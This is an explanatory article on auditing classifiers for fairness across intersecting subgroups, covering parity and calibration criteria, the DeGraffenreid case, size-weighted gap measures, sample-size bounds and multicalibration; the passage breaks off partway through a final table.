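# Fairness across rich families of subgroups, and how additive and multiplicative measures of unfairness affect auditing

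## Group fairness, and why checking one attribute at a time is not enough

Group fairness requires an automated decision procedure to treat different groups of people alike on average, as measured by a rate that an outsider can count, such as the share of each group that gets a loan. Police forces, criminal courts and lenders all use such procedures, and the usual check compares a few broad groups, like men with women or one race with another. Subgroup fairness extends the requirement to combinations of attributes, such as women over 60, and to groups with more complicated descriptions. There are too many of these groups to inspect one by one, so an auditor needs an efficient way to search for the badly treated ones. Whether an efficient search exists depends partly on how the auditor measures bad treatment.

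A rival standard, individual fairness, requires similar treatment for similar people. It protects each person, not just the average member of a group, but someone must first decide who is similar to whom. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) consider the main attraction of group criteria to be that an auditor can check them by counting, without any assumptions about the population.

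### Three criteria for a single group

Take a lender with 1,000 applicants. A binary classifier is a rule that turns what the lender knows about a person into one of two decisions, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Each applicant also has a true label, here 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would default. With illustrative counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
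| Would repay | 260 | 240 | 500 |
| Would default | 140 | 360 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate of a group is the share of its members that the classifier accepts. The base rate is the acceptance rate of the whole population, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. In much of statistics, "base rate" instead means the share of people whose true label is positive, which would be 50% here, but the definition that matters for subgroup fairness is the first one, used by Kearns and colleagues. A false positive is a person whom the classifier accepts although their true label is 0. The false positive rate is the share of people with true label 0 whom the classifier accepts, here 140 of the 500 who would default, or 28%. This is the base rate used for false positives. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted applicants who default, which is 140 out of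 400, or 35%.

Now split the same applicants by sex.

| | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Would default | Of these, accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 160 | 40% | 200 | 32 | 16% |
| Men | 600 | 240 | 40% | 300 | 108 | 36% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 500 | 140 | 28% |

Let D be the decision, y the true label and g the group indicator, which is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Statistical parity holds for a group when its acceptance rate equals the overall acceptance rate, Pr[D = 1 | g = 1] = Pr[D = 1]. The lender's classifier satisfies this exactly for both sexes. Equality of false positive rates is the same condition restricted to people with y = 0, Pr[D = 1 | g = 1, y = 0] = Pr[D = 1 | y = 0]. The classifier fails this condition because a man who would default is more than twice as likely to get a loan as a woman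 who would default. Whether a higher false positive rate helps or harms the men depends on the setting. If "accept" meant "select for a police search", a false positive would be an innocent person searched. In practice, auditors test for approximate equality, since finite samples rarely give exact equality even when the underlying rates match.

The third criterion applies to scores. A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of a positive label, here of repayment. The score is calibrated within a group when, for every value v, a fraction v of the group's members with score v really do have a positive label: Pr[y = 1 | score = v, g = 1] = v. Suppose the lender's decisions come from a score, and that it accepts everyone with a score of 0.8. The women's results might look like this:

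| Score | Women with this score | Of these, repay | Share repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 160 | 128 | 80% |

The score is calibrated for women but not for men. The classifier accepted 240 men, all with a score of 0.8, but only 132 of them (55%) repay. A loan officer who relied on the score would greatly overestimate how many of these men repay.

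### Race and sex, separately and together

All three criteria apply to one group at a time, and satisfying them for every race and every sex is little evidence that they hold for combinations of race and sex. The standard example comes from Kearns and colleagues. In it, race (black or white) and sex (male or female) are independent and each splits the population evenly, so a population of 1,000 contains 250 people of each combination. A classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women.

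| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Both races | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

An auditor who looks at the margins of the table finds four groups with an acceptance rate of 50%, equal to the base rate, so statistical parity holds exactly for race and for sex. Inside the table, every rate is 0% or 100%, as far from the base rate as possible. Neither race nor sex alone predicts the decision, but the two together determine it.

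Suppose the four combinations of race and sex are equally large, the base rate (the overall acceptance rate) is b, and black women are accepted at rate p. Parity for black people requires a rate of 2b − p for black men, since the two rates must average to b. Parity for women requires the same rate for white women, and parity for men then requires a rate of p for white men. Both single-attribute checks now pass, but p is still not fixed, and when b is 50% it can be anything from 0% to 100%. The example of Kearns and colleagues is the extreme case p = 0, but a classifier that accepted 35% of black women and white men and 65% of black men and white women would also pass both checks.

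The example also works for false positive rates if the true labels are coin flips, independent of race and sex. Each combination then contains about 125 true negatives. The classifier accepts all of them among black men and white women and none among the rest, so the false positive rate is 50% for each race and each sex, while the rates for the combinations are again 0% and 100%. Calibration can fail in the same way. If half of the 160 women with a score of 0.8 are black and half are white, and 48 of the 80 black women and all 80 white women repay, the total is still 128 and the score is still calibrated for women. But it is 20 percentage points too high for black women and 20 too low for white women.

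Kearns and colleagues named this pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party, though it can arise without intent. In their experiments, ordinary learning methods produced similar violations on real data. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) cites Buolamwini and Gebru's test of commercial image classifiers, in which the disparities for combinations of gender and skin tone were larger than the sum of the separate disparities. The paper also reports that most fairness measures still cover only single attributes and that recent bias audits mostly ignore combinations.

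### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

The problem arose in law before it arose in statistics, and writers on subgroup fairness often cite one lawsuit as an example. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (Eighth Circuit, 1977), five black women who had worked at General Motors' assembly plant in St. Louis sued the company and the United Automobile Workers in June 1975, on behalf of all black women whom the company had harmed in the same way. They mainly challenged the union contract's "last hired, first fired" layoff rule. They argued that General Motors had kept black women out of the plant for years, so those it eventually hired were at the bottom of the seniority list when a recession came.

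Before 1970 the plant's only black woman employee was a janitor. Some other women made seats and upholstery in the "cushion room", but until May 1970 the company barred women from most assembly-line work, citing state laws that capped women's working day at nine hours. It then hired 6 black women for production in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 it cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, laying off everyone hired after May 24, 1968, including every black woman in production.

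In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri dismissed the suit without a trial, after reconsidering his order of the previous September that open questions of fact and law ruled out summary judgment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but in his view it did not protect black women as a class of their own. The plaintiffs could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but combining the two would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. He rejected the sex claim on its merits, partly because the company had hired women before the Act took effect. He thought the race claim was viable but wanted it joined to another race case against General Motors. When the judge in that case refused,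 Wangelin dismissed the claim without prejudice, which left the plaintiffs free to bring it again.

He refused the combined class because he feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", a passage quoted in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989). The Eighth Circuit did not adopt his reasoning on appeal. It upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claims because a Supreme Court ruling issued in the meantime protected neutral seniority systems, even where they carried forward discrimination from before the Act. It sent the race claim back to the lower court.

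Kimberlé Crenshaw, a law professor, used the case as the first example in her argument for what she called intersectionality. She pointed out that the women General Motors had hired early were white, so the court had judged the treatment of black women by the treatment of white women. Under that approach, the law protects black women only where their experience matches that of white women or black men. Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an injury can come from one direction or several at once, and where it makes no sense to withhold the ambulance until someone identifies the driver responsible. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination also brings a combined claim, since white women do not suffer the alleged harm because of their race, nor black men because of their sex. Yet Crenshaw found no court that had rejected a white man's claim for that reason.

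Computer scientists tend to simplify the case. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, illustrate it with a table in which a company hires 50 black men, 50 white women and nobody else. This repeats the example of Kearns and colleagues, and it shows the mathematics well, but it does not describe what happened in St. Louis. The dispute there was about layoffs more than hiring rates, the plant had openly restricted women's work, and the judge never found that it treated black workers fairly. The plant's single-attribute rates were probably not balanced. The case does illustrate a court's refusal to treat black women as a group in their own right.

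The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980) matches the arithmetic more closely. Dafro Jefferies, a black woman, applied for one of two posts that a white woman and a black man had previously held, and her employer gave a post to another black man. The trial court rejected her claims of race and sex discrimination one at a time, noting among other things that women held 16 of the 36 supervisory positions. The Fifth Circuit held that the trial court also had to consider the combined claim, because discrimination against black women can exist where black men and white women suffer none. An employer's fair treatment of those two groups is therefore no defense. The judges relied on the word "or" in the statute's list of protected traits, and on Congress's refusal to insert "solely" before "sex". They did not find that Jefferies had suffered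 discrimination.

### Which subgroups, and which measure

Wangelin's worry about permutation and combination still applies even when his conclusion is rejected. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 complete combinations. An auditor cannot protect every possible set of people because, as Kearns and colleagues observe, any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. The usual solution is to fix a subgroup family in advance, a collection of groups that can all be described in the same simple form.

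The other open question is how to measure the unfairness that one subgroup suffers, which is harder when the subgroup is small. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another of Crenshaw's cases, the court let a black woman use statistics on black women only. It found insufficient evidence of discrimination in supervisory jobs because promoting just two black women would have brought the group to its expected share. At General Motors, the size of the disparity depends heavily on the measure. About 25% of all workers lost their jobs in the layoffs, compared with more than 99% of black women, going by the count of 155 black women in late 1973. The difference is about 74 percentage points and the ratio is nearly four to one, but weighting the difference by black women's share of the workforce, which was under 2%, reduces it to about 1.3 points.

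## Parity across a whole family of subgroups

An auditor who requires parity in many subgroups at once must first specify which subgroups count. The subgroup family G is the set of their group indicators g. A short rule can define G without listing every group. For example, "all conjunctions of these ten attributes" defines tens of thousands of groups.

### The usual families

The simplest family consists of conjunctions, such as "woman and over 60". For each of d yes-or-no attributes, a conjunction can require it, exclude it or leave it open, which gives 3^d groups. These include the whole population (every attribute left open) and the 2^d complete combinations (none left open). Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's hate speech policy as a real example. According to a 2017 ProPublica investigation, the policy protected any group defined by a combination of protected attributes, so black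 women counted as a group of their own.

A halfspace gives every attribute a weight and includes everyone whose weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Every conjunction of yes-or-no attributes is a halfspace. For example, "women over 60" is the halfspace that gives one point for being a woman and one for being over 60, with a threshold of 1.5. Some halfspaces are not conjunctions, such as "at least two of black, female and over 60". Kearns and colleagues used halfspaces in their experiments on 1,994 U.S. communities, defining them with 18 real-valued attributes, most of which were racial statistics. There are infinitely many such halfspaces, but many contain exactly the same communities, so they can split the 1,994 communities in at most about 7 × 10^43 ways, compared with roughly 10^600 conceivable groups.

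A decision tree sorts people by a few yes-or-no questions, and the next question can depend on the last answer. A tree that splits on race and then sex can form a group of only black men and white women, which no halfspace can do. Circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates, are more general still. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) suggest conjunctions of four attributes or trees of limited depth as families. At the extreme, they suggest all circuits of polynomial size, which would cover every group that a computer can identify efficiently.

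| Family on ten yes-or-no attributes | Example | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of exactly four attributes | Black, female, over 60 and a citizen | 3,360 |
| All conjunctions | Woman and over 60 | 59,049 |
| Decision trees, at most two questions per person | Black men and white women together | at most 16,000 |
| Halfspaces | People with at least six of the ten attributes | at most about 7 × 10^23 |
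| Circuits of 20 gates | Any rule that 20 gates can compute | at most about 4 × 10^68 |
| Every possible group | Any selection from the 1,024 complete combinations | about 2 × 10^308 |

A bigger family of subgroups gives stronger protection, but it has drawbacks. Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions because a halfspace can combine parts of several groups, which makes it hard to say whom the classifier treats badly or to design a remedy for them. Conjunctions also restrict the classifier less, so it can be more accurate.

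Authors also differ on which attributes may define a group. Kearns and colleagues allow only protected attributes. Their auditor sees those attributes, the decision and the true label, but may not know what else the classifier uses, such as consumer data bought by a credit scoring company. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow all the available data, so some of their groups have no explicit link to a sensitive attribute. They describe a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low score because it is more profitable to learn about people elsewhere. This harms the creditworthy members of that community, and identifying them requires data on finances as well as community membership. The wider choice of attributes suits calibration, since the true probabilities are calibrated in every group, but not parity, which would then require a lender to accept people with and without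 a history of default at the same rate.

### The size-weighted gap

For statistical parity, Kearns and colleagues require every g in G to satisfy

Pr[g = 1] × |Pr[D = 1 | g = 1] − Pr[D = 1]| ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. The first factor is the subgroup's share of the population. The second is its conditional gap, the distance between its acceptance rate and the base rate. The product is the size-weighted gap, and a subgroup whose size-weighted gap exceeds γ is a certificate of unfairness. With γ = 0.01, the acceptance rate of a group that makes up 20% of the population may differ from the base rate by 5 percentage points, and that of a 5% group by 20 points. A group below 1% can never violate the criterion, a leniency toward the mistreatment of small minorities that critics reject.

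The product has a simpler form. Since g and D only take the values 0 and 1, the average of g × D is the share of people who belong to the group and get accepted. The covariance of membership and decision is therefore

Cov(g, D) = Pr[g = 1, D = 1] − Pr[g = 1] Pr[D = 1]
= Pr[g = 1] × (Pr[D = 1 | g = 1] − Pr[D = 1]),

and the size-weighted gap is its absolute value. It is zero exactly when membership and decision are independent.

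Replacing g by 1 − g flips the sign of the covariance, so a group and its complement always have the same size-weighted gap. For example, suppose a classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women, and its base rate is 1/2. Black men are 1/4 of the population and are all accepted, so their size-weighted gap is 1/4 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/8. Everyone else makes up 3/4 of the population and is accepted at a rate of 1/3, so their gap is 3/4 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/8. Kearns and colleagues therefore note that their criterion ignores a group when either the group or its complement is tiny.

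The covariance form also shows that if the base rate is b, no group has a size-weighted gap above b(1 − b), which is the value for the group of all accepted people. This bound is at most 1/4, so every classifier satisfies a tolerance γ above 1/4, although the definition allows any γ up to 1. In the example, the accepted people are the black men and the white women, and the group they form together has the maximum size-weighted gap of 1/4. A family of two-question decision trees contains this group, but conjunctions and halfspaces do not, so the largest size-weighted gap for them is 1/8. With a tolerance of 0.2, an auditor would therefore pass the classifier when checking conjunctions or halfspaces and fail it when checking the decision trees.

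### The false positive version

For false positive rates, the condition becomes

Pr[g = 1, y = 0] × |Pr[D = 1 | g = 1, y = 0] − Pr[D = 1 | y = 0]| ≤ γ.

The weight is now the share of the whole population that belongs to the group and has a true label of 0, which equals Pr[y = 0] × Pr[g = 1 | y = 0]. The left side is therefore Pr[y = 0] times the ordinary size-weighted gap among people with y = 0. So an auditor can use any method for auditing parity to audit false positive rates, after removing everyone with a true label of 1.

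In the lending example of the previous section, 500 of the 1,000 applicants would default, and 60% of those are men. The men's false positive rate is 36%, against 28% overall, so their size-weighted gap among true negatives is 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048. Multiplying by Pr[y = 0] = 0.5 gives 0.024. The women have a 40% share and a gap of 12 points, which necessarily gives the same result.

The rescaling matters when few people have y = 0. If only 5% of applicants would default, the false positive measure cannot exceed 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.0125 for any group, so every classifier would satisfy a tolerance of 0.02, which might be sensible for acceptance rates. An auditor who wants the same strictness has to multiply the tolerance γ by Pr[y = 0].

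It is debatable whether unequal false positive rates are unfair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were as good as anyone could hope for, since nobody could have known in advance which days would stay dry. Yet the dry days in the first city had been given an 80% chance of rain, compared with 20% in the second. A gap in false positive rates can therefore reflect real differences in risk, and a certificate of unfairness under this criterion is weaker evidence of discrimination where outcomes are hard to predict.

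### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

A second measure, built for comparing two populations, leads to the same worst group. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) introduced it as a distance that an auditor can estimate from a reasonable amount of data. Write Pr₁ and Pr₂ for probabilities in the two populations. The Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) is the largest difference in any group's share:

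MSD = max over g in G of |Pr₁[g = 1] − Pr₂[g = 1]|.

The original definition uses conjunctions, for which the number of samples needed for estimation grows only linearly with the number of attributes. If G contained every possible group, the same formula would give total variation, a standard distance, and the number of samples needed could grow exponentially.

To audit a classifier, let the first population be the accepted people and the second the rejected. Němeček and colleagues proved in 2026 that each group's discrepancy is then a fixed multiple of its size-weighted gap. With b for the base rate, the definition of conditional probability gives

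Pr[g = 1 | D = 1] − Pr[g = 1 | D = 0]
= Pr[g = 1, D = 1] / b − Pr[g = 1, D = 0] / (1 − b)
= ((1 − b) Pr[g = 1, D = 1] − b Pr[g = 1, D = 0]) / (b(1 − b)).

In the numerator, the two terms with a factor b add up to b Pr[g = 1], because every member of the group is either accepted or rejected. What remains is Pr[g = 1, D = 1] − b Pr[g = 1], which is the covariance of g and D. So

discrepancy of g = (size-weighted gap of g) / (b(1 − b)).

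The denominator does not depend on g, so the group that maximizes one side also maximizes the other. This holds for any family of subgroups, as long as the classifier accepts some people and rejects others. In the two-attribute example, Black men make up half of the accepted people and none of the rejected. The discrepancy is therefore 1/2, which equals 1/8 divided by 1/4.

The two measures rank groups identically, but their values can differ greatly. At a base rate of 50%, the discrepancy is 4 times the size-weighted gap, and at 2% it is 51 times. Suppose an employer accepts 2% of applicants, and half of those accepted come from a group that makes up 1% of applicants and is never rejected. The size-weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, which is within a tolerance of 0.01, while the discrepancy is 0.5. A fixed tolerance γ on the size-weighted gap therefore allows large discrepancies when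 a classifier is highly selective. Němeček and colleagues warn that the difference between the measures can also affect training, when a learning method has to keep one of them below a limit. It does not affect detection, and they search for the worst group under either measure with mixed-integer optimization, a general method for finding exact solutions.

### Why the family cannot contain every group

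Any classifier that makes mistakes looks unfair if the people it misclassifies are treated as a subgroup. In the lending example, the 140 applicants who would default but got a loan have a false positive rate of 100%, against 28% overall. Weighted by the size of the group, the gap is 0.14 × 0.72, or about 0.10. Such a subgroup exists for every classifier that accepts some, but not all, of the people whose true label is negative. Similarly, the group of all accepted people has an acceptance rate of 100%, which violates statistical parity unless the classifier accepts everyone.

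Such groups are no evidence of bias. If a lender decided each application by coin flip, the decisions would be independent of membership in any group fixed beforehand. The approved applicants would still form a group with a size-weighted gap of about 1/4, but if the lender flipped the coins again, the same people would do no better than anyone else. Kearns and colleagues call this overfitting a fairness constraint. They criticize an earlier auditing method by Zhang and Neill, which tries to search all subgroups, for the same reason. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider an auditor who finds, after the outcomes are known, a group that did better than its scores predicted. The learning algorithm may have underestimated the group's potential, or the group may have been lucky. They propose holding the algorithm responsible only for groups it could have identified efficiently from the data.

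*Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022) shows that if a score is calibrated for every way of dividing a population, it must be 1 for everyone with a positive label and 0 for everyone else. This is because a group can consist of one person. The share of that group with a positive label is either 0 or 1, and a calibrated score has to equal it. Tolerating errors barely helps, because if the score may be off by at most ε for each group, it may be off by at most ε for each person. Error rates can be equal across all divisions only if the score gives everyone with the same label the same value. Such a score either separates the two labels perfectly or is the same for the whole population.

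Stewart's conditions give a group of one person the same weight as a group of thousands. Weighting groups by size removes the problem of single people, since one person in 1,000 can add at most 0.001 to the measured unfairness. But the 140 wrongly accepted applicants are still a problem because they form a large group, so the family of subgroups must be limited even with size weighting.

### VC dimension and the amount of data

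The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexibly a family can pick people out. A family shatters a set of k people if, for each of the set's 2^k subsets, it has a group that contains everyone in the subset and no one else in the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. Halfspaces over two attributes have VC dimension three, because they shatter any three people who do not lie on a line but never shatter four. In the race-and-sex table, for example, no straight line separates black men and white women from black women and white men.

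Halfspaces over d real-valued attributes have VC dimension d + 1, which is 19 for the 18 attributes in the experiments of Kearns and colleagues. Shattering k people takes at least 2^k groups, so the VC dimension of a finite family is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. The 59,049 conjunctions of ten attributes therefore have VC dimension at most 15, and the exact value is 10. The family of all groups shatters any set of people in which no two have the same attributes.

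Kearns and colleagues use a standard result, uniform convergence, to connect this number to sample size. Draw m people at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the size-weighted gap in the sample is close to the true one for all groups in G and all classifiers in a class H at the same time, with an error of at most

Õ(√(((VC(H) + VC(G)) log m + log(1/δ)) / m)).

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. VC(H) appears because a learner may choose its classifier after looking at the data. An audit of one classifier fixed beforehand does not need the VC(H) term, so an error of at most ε requires a sample on the order of VC(G)/ε² people.

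For a finite family, a short calculation gives an actual number. The sample covariance of g and D equals the sample average of g × (D − b), minus the group's sample share times the error in the sample base rate. It is therefore within ε of the truth if the average and the sample base rate are each within ε/2 of their true values. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, each of these fails with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). There is one average per group plus one base rate. Adding up the failure probabilities and requiring a total of at most δ gives

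m ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2(|G| + 1)/δ),

where |G| is the number of groups. For all 59,049 conjunctions of ten attributes, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 293,500 people. Checking one group with the same method takes about 87,600, so 59,049 groups cost little more than three times as much data as one. Thirty attributes define about 3.5 billion times as many conjunctions as ten, yet the required sample only grows to about 733,000. Precision is far more expensive than the number of groups, though an auditor content with ε = 0.02 needs only a quarter as many people.

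These are worst-case figures, and real errors are often smaller. On a small dataset, though, the worst-case error can exceed the tolerances being tested. With 1,994 communities and a VC dimension of 19, the square root of 19/1,994 is about 0.1, even before including the hidden factors, while Kearns and colleagues tried tolerances only up to 0.029 in their main experiment. They avoided the issue by treating the dataset as the entire population, so their results describe those communities and come with no useful guarantee for others.

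With enough data, the bound guarantees that the worst group in the sample is nearly the worst in the population, but finding that group can take exponential time, so an audit may still be infeasible.

### Objections to the choice of family

The discussion so far takes the attributes as given, but one common objection is that intersections have no natural end. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) counts 6 religions, 7 races, 20 countries of origin and 3 sexual orientations in a typical survey, which makes 2,520 combinations, and says it is unclear when an auditor should stop refining them. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups for a European audit before including age. Kong (2022) argues in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that the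 regress ends with groups of one person. The standard would then compare individuals without regard to race or sex, and would no longer focus on the women of color it was supposed to protect.

In mathematical terms, weighting the gap by group size ends the regress into ever-smaller subgroups. At a base rate of 50% and γ = 0.01, no group below 2% of the population can violate the criterion. If all attributes are independent and split the population evenly, a conjunction of six attributes covers 1/64 of the population, or about 1.6%, so checking conjunctions of more than five attributes cannot reveal further violations.

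This answer does not resolve Kong's main complaint. Kong argues that an auditor who avoids the regress by keeping only statistically convenient groups has gerrymandered again, because oppression itself can make a group rare in the data. Kong is right that no theorem about sample size can determine who deserves protection. The theorem shows what an auditor can verify, but a group may suffer discrimination even if it is too small for an auditor to verify this.

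Choosing the attributes raises the same difficulty. Kong imagines a company whose past hires included many successful Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees, but few successful Asian men with U.S. citizenship and West Coast degrees. A hiring algorithm trained on these records would favor the first group. It is not obvious whether the second group needs protection or has just been unlucky. Legal lists of protected attributes offer some guidance, but Kong notes that they are slow to change, and protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively new. Some attributes are never recorded. The airport body scanners that Kong discusses make the operator select "male" or "female", so an auditor with the scanner's records could not define the group of nonbinary travelers. An attribute's relevance can also change. Stewart borrows an example from Amartya Sen, in which wearing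 size 8 shoes doesn't matter until a shortage gives the people who need them a common grievance.

Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, replies that infinite regress is a serious problem only in the abstract. Real audits have a purpose, which narrows the choice of attributes. Crenshaw needed only two races and two sexes to make her point about the law. A test of legal compliance needs the legally protected attributes, and a single attribute can be enough to refute the claim that a model is fair. Wang concedes that domain expertise is no definitive guide. This seems the best available answer to the regress, but it relies on people who know the setting and can defend their choice of attributes. An auditor can make the choice easier to defend by publishing the family of subgroups along with the result.

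*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) counts only groups that represent plausible causes of inequality in the setting at hand, such as women in a sexist society. It contrasts this with multicalibration, which requires calibration across a whole family of groups limited by computing power. The causal test would exclude the set of misclassified people, and the paper conjectures that it would make arbitrary group definitions harder in practice. But the test requires causal knowledge before the audit begins, which is awkward when the audit is meant to find mistreatment that nobody suspected.

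Legal theorists often require social salience instead. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, for whom a group is salient if perceived membership matters to social interactions in many contexts. A halfspace over 18 census variables would almost certainly fail this test. Philosophers disagree on whether salience matters. Sophia Moreau holds that mistreating a random collection of people can be wrong without being discrimination in the legal sense, whereas Benjamin Eidelson would call hiring by eye color discrimination even if eye color is not salient. The dispute matters less to an auditor, because a family that contains all the salient groups protects them however many meaningless groups it also contains. The extra groups reduce accuracy somewhat, and the worst group an audit returns may be one that nobody recognizes. A human reviewer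 can then judge whether the certificate describes a real grievance.

A more fundamental criticism is that attributes are the wrong thing to look at. Kong argues that intersectionality concerns how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together, and that splitting people into finer categories does not address those structures. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a review of the field, reports that many papers citing the literature on intersectionality reduce it to parity among subgroups. Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten, in *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”*, object that protected attributes force identities into fixed categories, and propose using personas instead.

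Kong illustrates the worry with a graduate program in philosophy to which 30 white men and 3 black women apply. The program admits a third of each group, 10 men and 1 woman. Parity holds exactly, but the field stays as white and male as before. Kong concludes that fairness may require a higher admission rate for black women. The example is a good reason not to equate parity with justice, but parity is still worth measuring. If the program had admitted 11 white men and no black women, comparing admission rates would have given the first sign of trouble, though only a sign, because just three black women applied.

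## Multiaccuracy and multicalibration: accurate scores in every subgroup

Statistical parity compares a group's acceptance rate with the overall rate, whether or not the decisions were right. An auditor can also require a risk score to be accurate in every subgroup of a family. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined two versions of this requirement. Multiaccuracy requires the score to be right on average in each subgroup. Multicalibration is stricter and requires the score to be calibrated in each subgroup, meaning right on average at every score level.

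### Right on average, or right at every score level

Let s be a person's score, y the true label and g a group indicator, and let E stand for the average over the population. A score is multiaccurate with tolerance α if every g in the family G satisfies

|E[g × (s − y)]| ≤ α.

Since g is 0 outside the group, the left side equals the group's share of the population times the distance between its average score and its share of positive labels. Like the size-weighted gap, it gives small groups little weight. Multicalibration applies the same test at each score level v and adds up the results:

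Σᵥ |E[g × 1{s = v} × (s − y)]| ≤ α,

where 1{s = v} is 1 for people with score v and 0 for everyone else. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, use formulas of this kind. Taking absolute values before adding stops an error at one level from canceling an error at another.

Here is a score for 400 loan applicants that is multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. The family contains three groups: women, men and everyone.

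| Group | Score | People | Repay | Share repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Women | 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Men | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Men | 0.6 | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The average score is 0.5 in all three groups, and half of each group repays, so the score is exactly multiaccurate. It is also calibrated for the population as a whole, because 80 of the 200 people with a score of 0.4 repay, as do 120 of the 200 with a score of 0.6. But every score is off by 20 percentage points among women and among men. The women's multicalibration error is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1. A lender who accepts everyone with a score of 0.6 accepts the women who are less likely to repay.

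In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) use the name calibrated multiaccuracy for the combination in this example, multiaccuracy plus calibration over the whole population. They rank it between multiaccuracy and multicalibration, both in strength and in how hard it is to achieve. Multiaccuracy is easy to achieve, since an ordinary regression on the group indicators does so, but it is also weak. They construct a case in which membership of a single group predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, while no rule that uses only a certain multiaccurate score beats a coin flip. If a multiaccurate score is also calibrated overall, predicting a positive label whenever the score exceeds 1/2 is at least as accurate as the best prediction from any one group. Calibrated multiaccuracy is only a little harder to achieve than multiaccuracy, but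 as the table shows, it does not protect the women.

### Errors within the group, or weighted by its size

The original definition did not weight errors by group size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limited the error inside each group and left out groups below a size floor, written φ here. For every group with Pr[g = 1] ≥ φ, their version of multiaccuracy requires

|E[s − y | g = 1]| ≤ α.

Their version of multicalibration sets aside at most a fraction α of the group's members and requires, for the rest, that every score level v satisfy

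|v − Pr[y = 1 | s = v, g = 1]| ≤ α.

Strictly, they compare the score with each person's true probability of a positive label, which nobody can observe, but in large groups this makes little difference. Some members are set aside because some score levels may have too few people to check.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measured the error relative to the size of each score level so that a lender couldn't hide a badly wrong score by spreading it over hundreds of slightly different values. This would work if each level only had to keep its size-weighted error below α, because each value would apply to too few people to exceed the limit. The size-weighted formula also prevents this by adding up the errors across levels.

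Converting the original form into the size-weighted form barely weakens the guarantee. If the tolerance and the size floor both equal ε, a group below the floor has a size-weighted error of at most ε, because no score is off by more than 1. A larger group has an error of at most 2ε, because the members set aside and the remaining members each contribute at most ε.

The reverse conversion loses much more, because it divides by the group's size. To guarantee an average error of at most α in every group above the floor φ, the size-weighted error must be at most αφ. For multicalibration it must be at most α²φ. The average error over the group's members is then at most α², so at most a fraction α of them can have a score level that is off by more than α. With α = 0.1 and φ = 0.05, the size-weighted tolerance for multicalibration is 0.0005. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness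 to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, prove the case where the tolerance equals the floor. A size-weighted error of ε then guarantees √ε for multiaccuracy and the cube root of ε for multicalibration. At ε = 0.001, that is about 0.03 for multiaccuracy and 0.1 for multicalibration.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration*, propose a compromise in which the tolerance is proportional to the square root of the group's share. They show that a learner can achieve this with a sample on the order of 1/ε⁴ people. The next table compares the average error each form allows inside a group when ε = 0.01.

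| Form | Group of 25% | Group of 4% | Group of 1% |
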